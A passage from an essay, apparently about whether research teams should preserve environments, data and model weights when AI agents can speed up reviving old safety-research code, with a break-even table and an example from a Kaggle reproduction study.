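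If agents halve both times, roughly the effect that Nadgir and colleagues measured, the image saves 25 hours. At the same chance of revival, the expected saving is 2.5 hours, which is less than the time it takes to make the image. If agents make the work ten times faster, the expected saving falls to half an hour.

| What the team preserves | Hours to prepare | Hours saved by a revival | Break-even chance of revival |
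|---|---|---|---|
| Container image, no agents | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| Container image, repair twice as fast | 4 | 25 | 16% |
| Container image, repair ten times as fast | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Container image, repair ten times as fast and an agent prepares the image | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 60,000 human judgments, with or without agents | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The hours for the container image are invented, and nobody has measured the chance that a typical safety tool will be revived. But the example shows that the answer depends on more than repair time. Agents can also prepare the image, as the fourth row assumes, leaving the student half an hour of checking. If reviving an old project takes an afternoon instead of two weeks, more people will try, which raises p.

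A saved environment also lets the new group check a repaired program on texts whose outputs the student did not save. An agent might be able to rebuild the old environment, but the group would need a way to check that the rebuilt one had the right software versions.

Faster repair doesn't help when data is lost. The last row of the table uses the 60,000 human judgments from OpenAI's summarization experiment. Uploading them might take an hour, which is worthwhile even if the chance that someone revives the project is only one in a thousand. A language model could quickly produce 60,000 new judgments, but the experiment would then be about the model's preferences instead of people's.

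Lost weights are a similar problem, because an agent can repeat the student's training but can't recover the same model. It also can't rerun an experiment on a closed model that the owner has retired, however well it repairs the code.

Reference outputs become more useful as repair gets easier, because agents produce more code that runs and someone has to check whether it is right. In the Kaggle experiment, 5,382 notebooks ran without errors after the repairs, but 1,174 of them (22 percent) still failed to reproduce their original result. Jin and colleagues could identify these only because Kaggle had kept the old scores.
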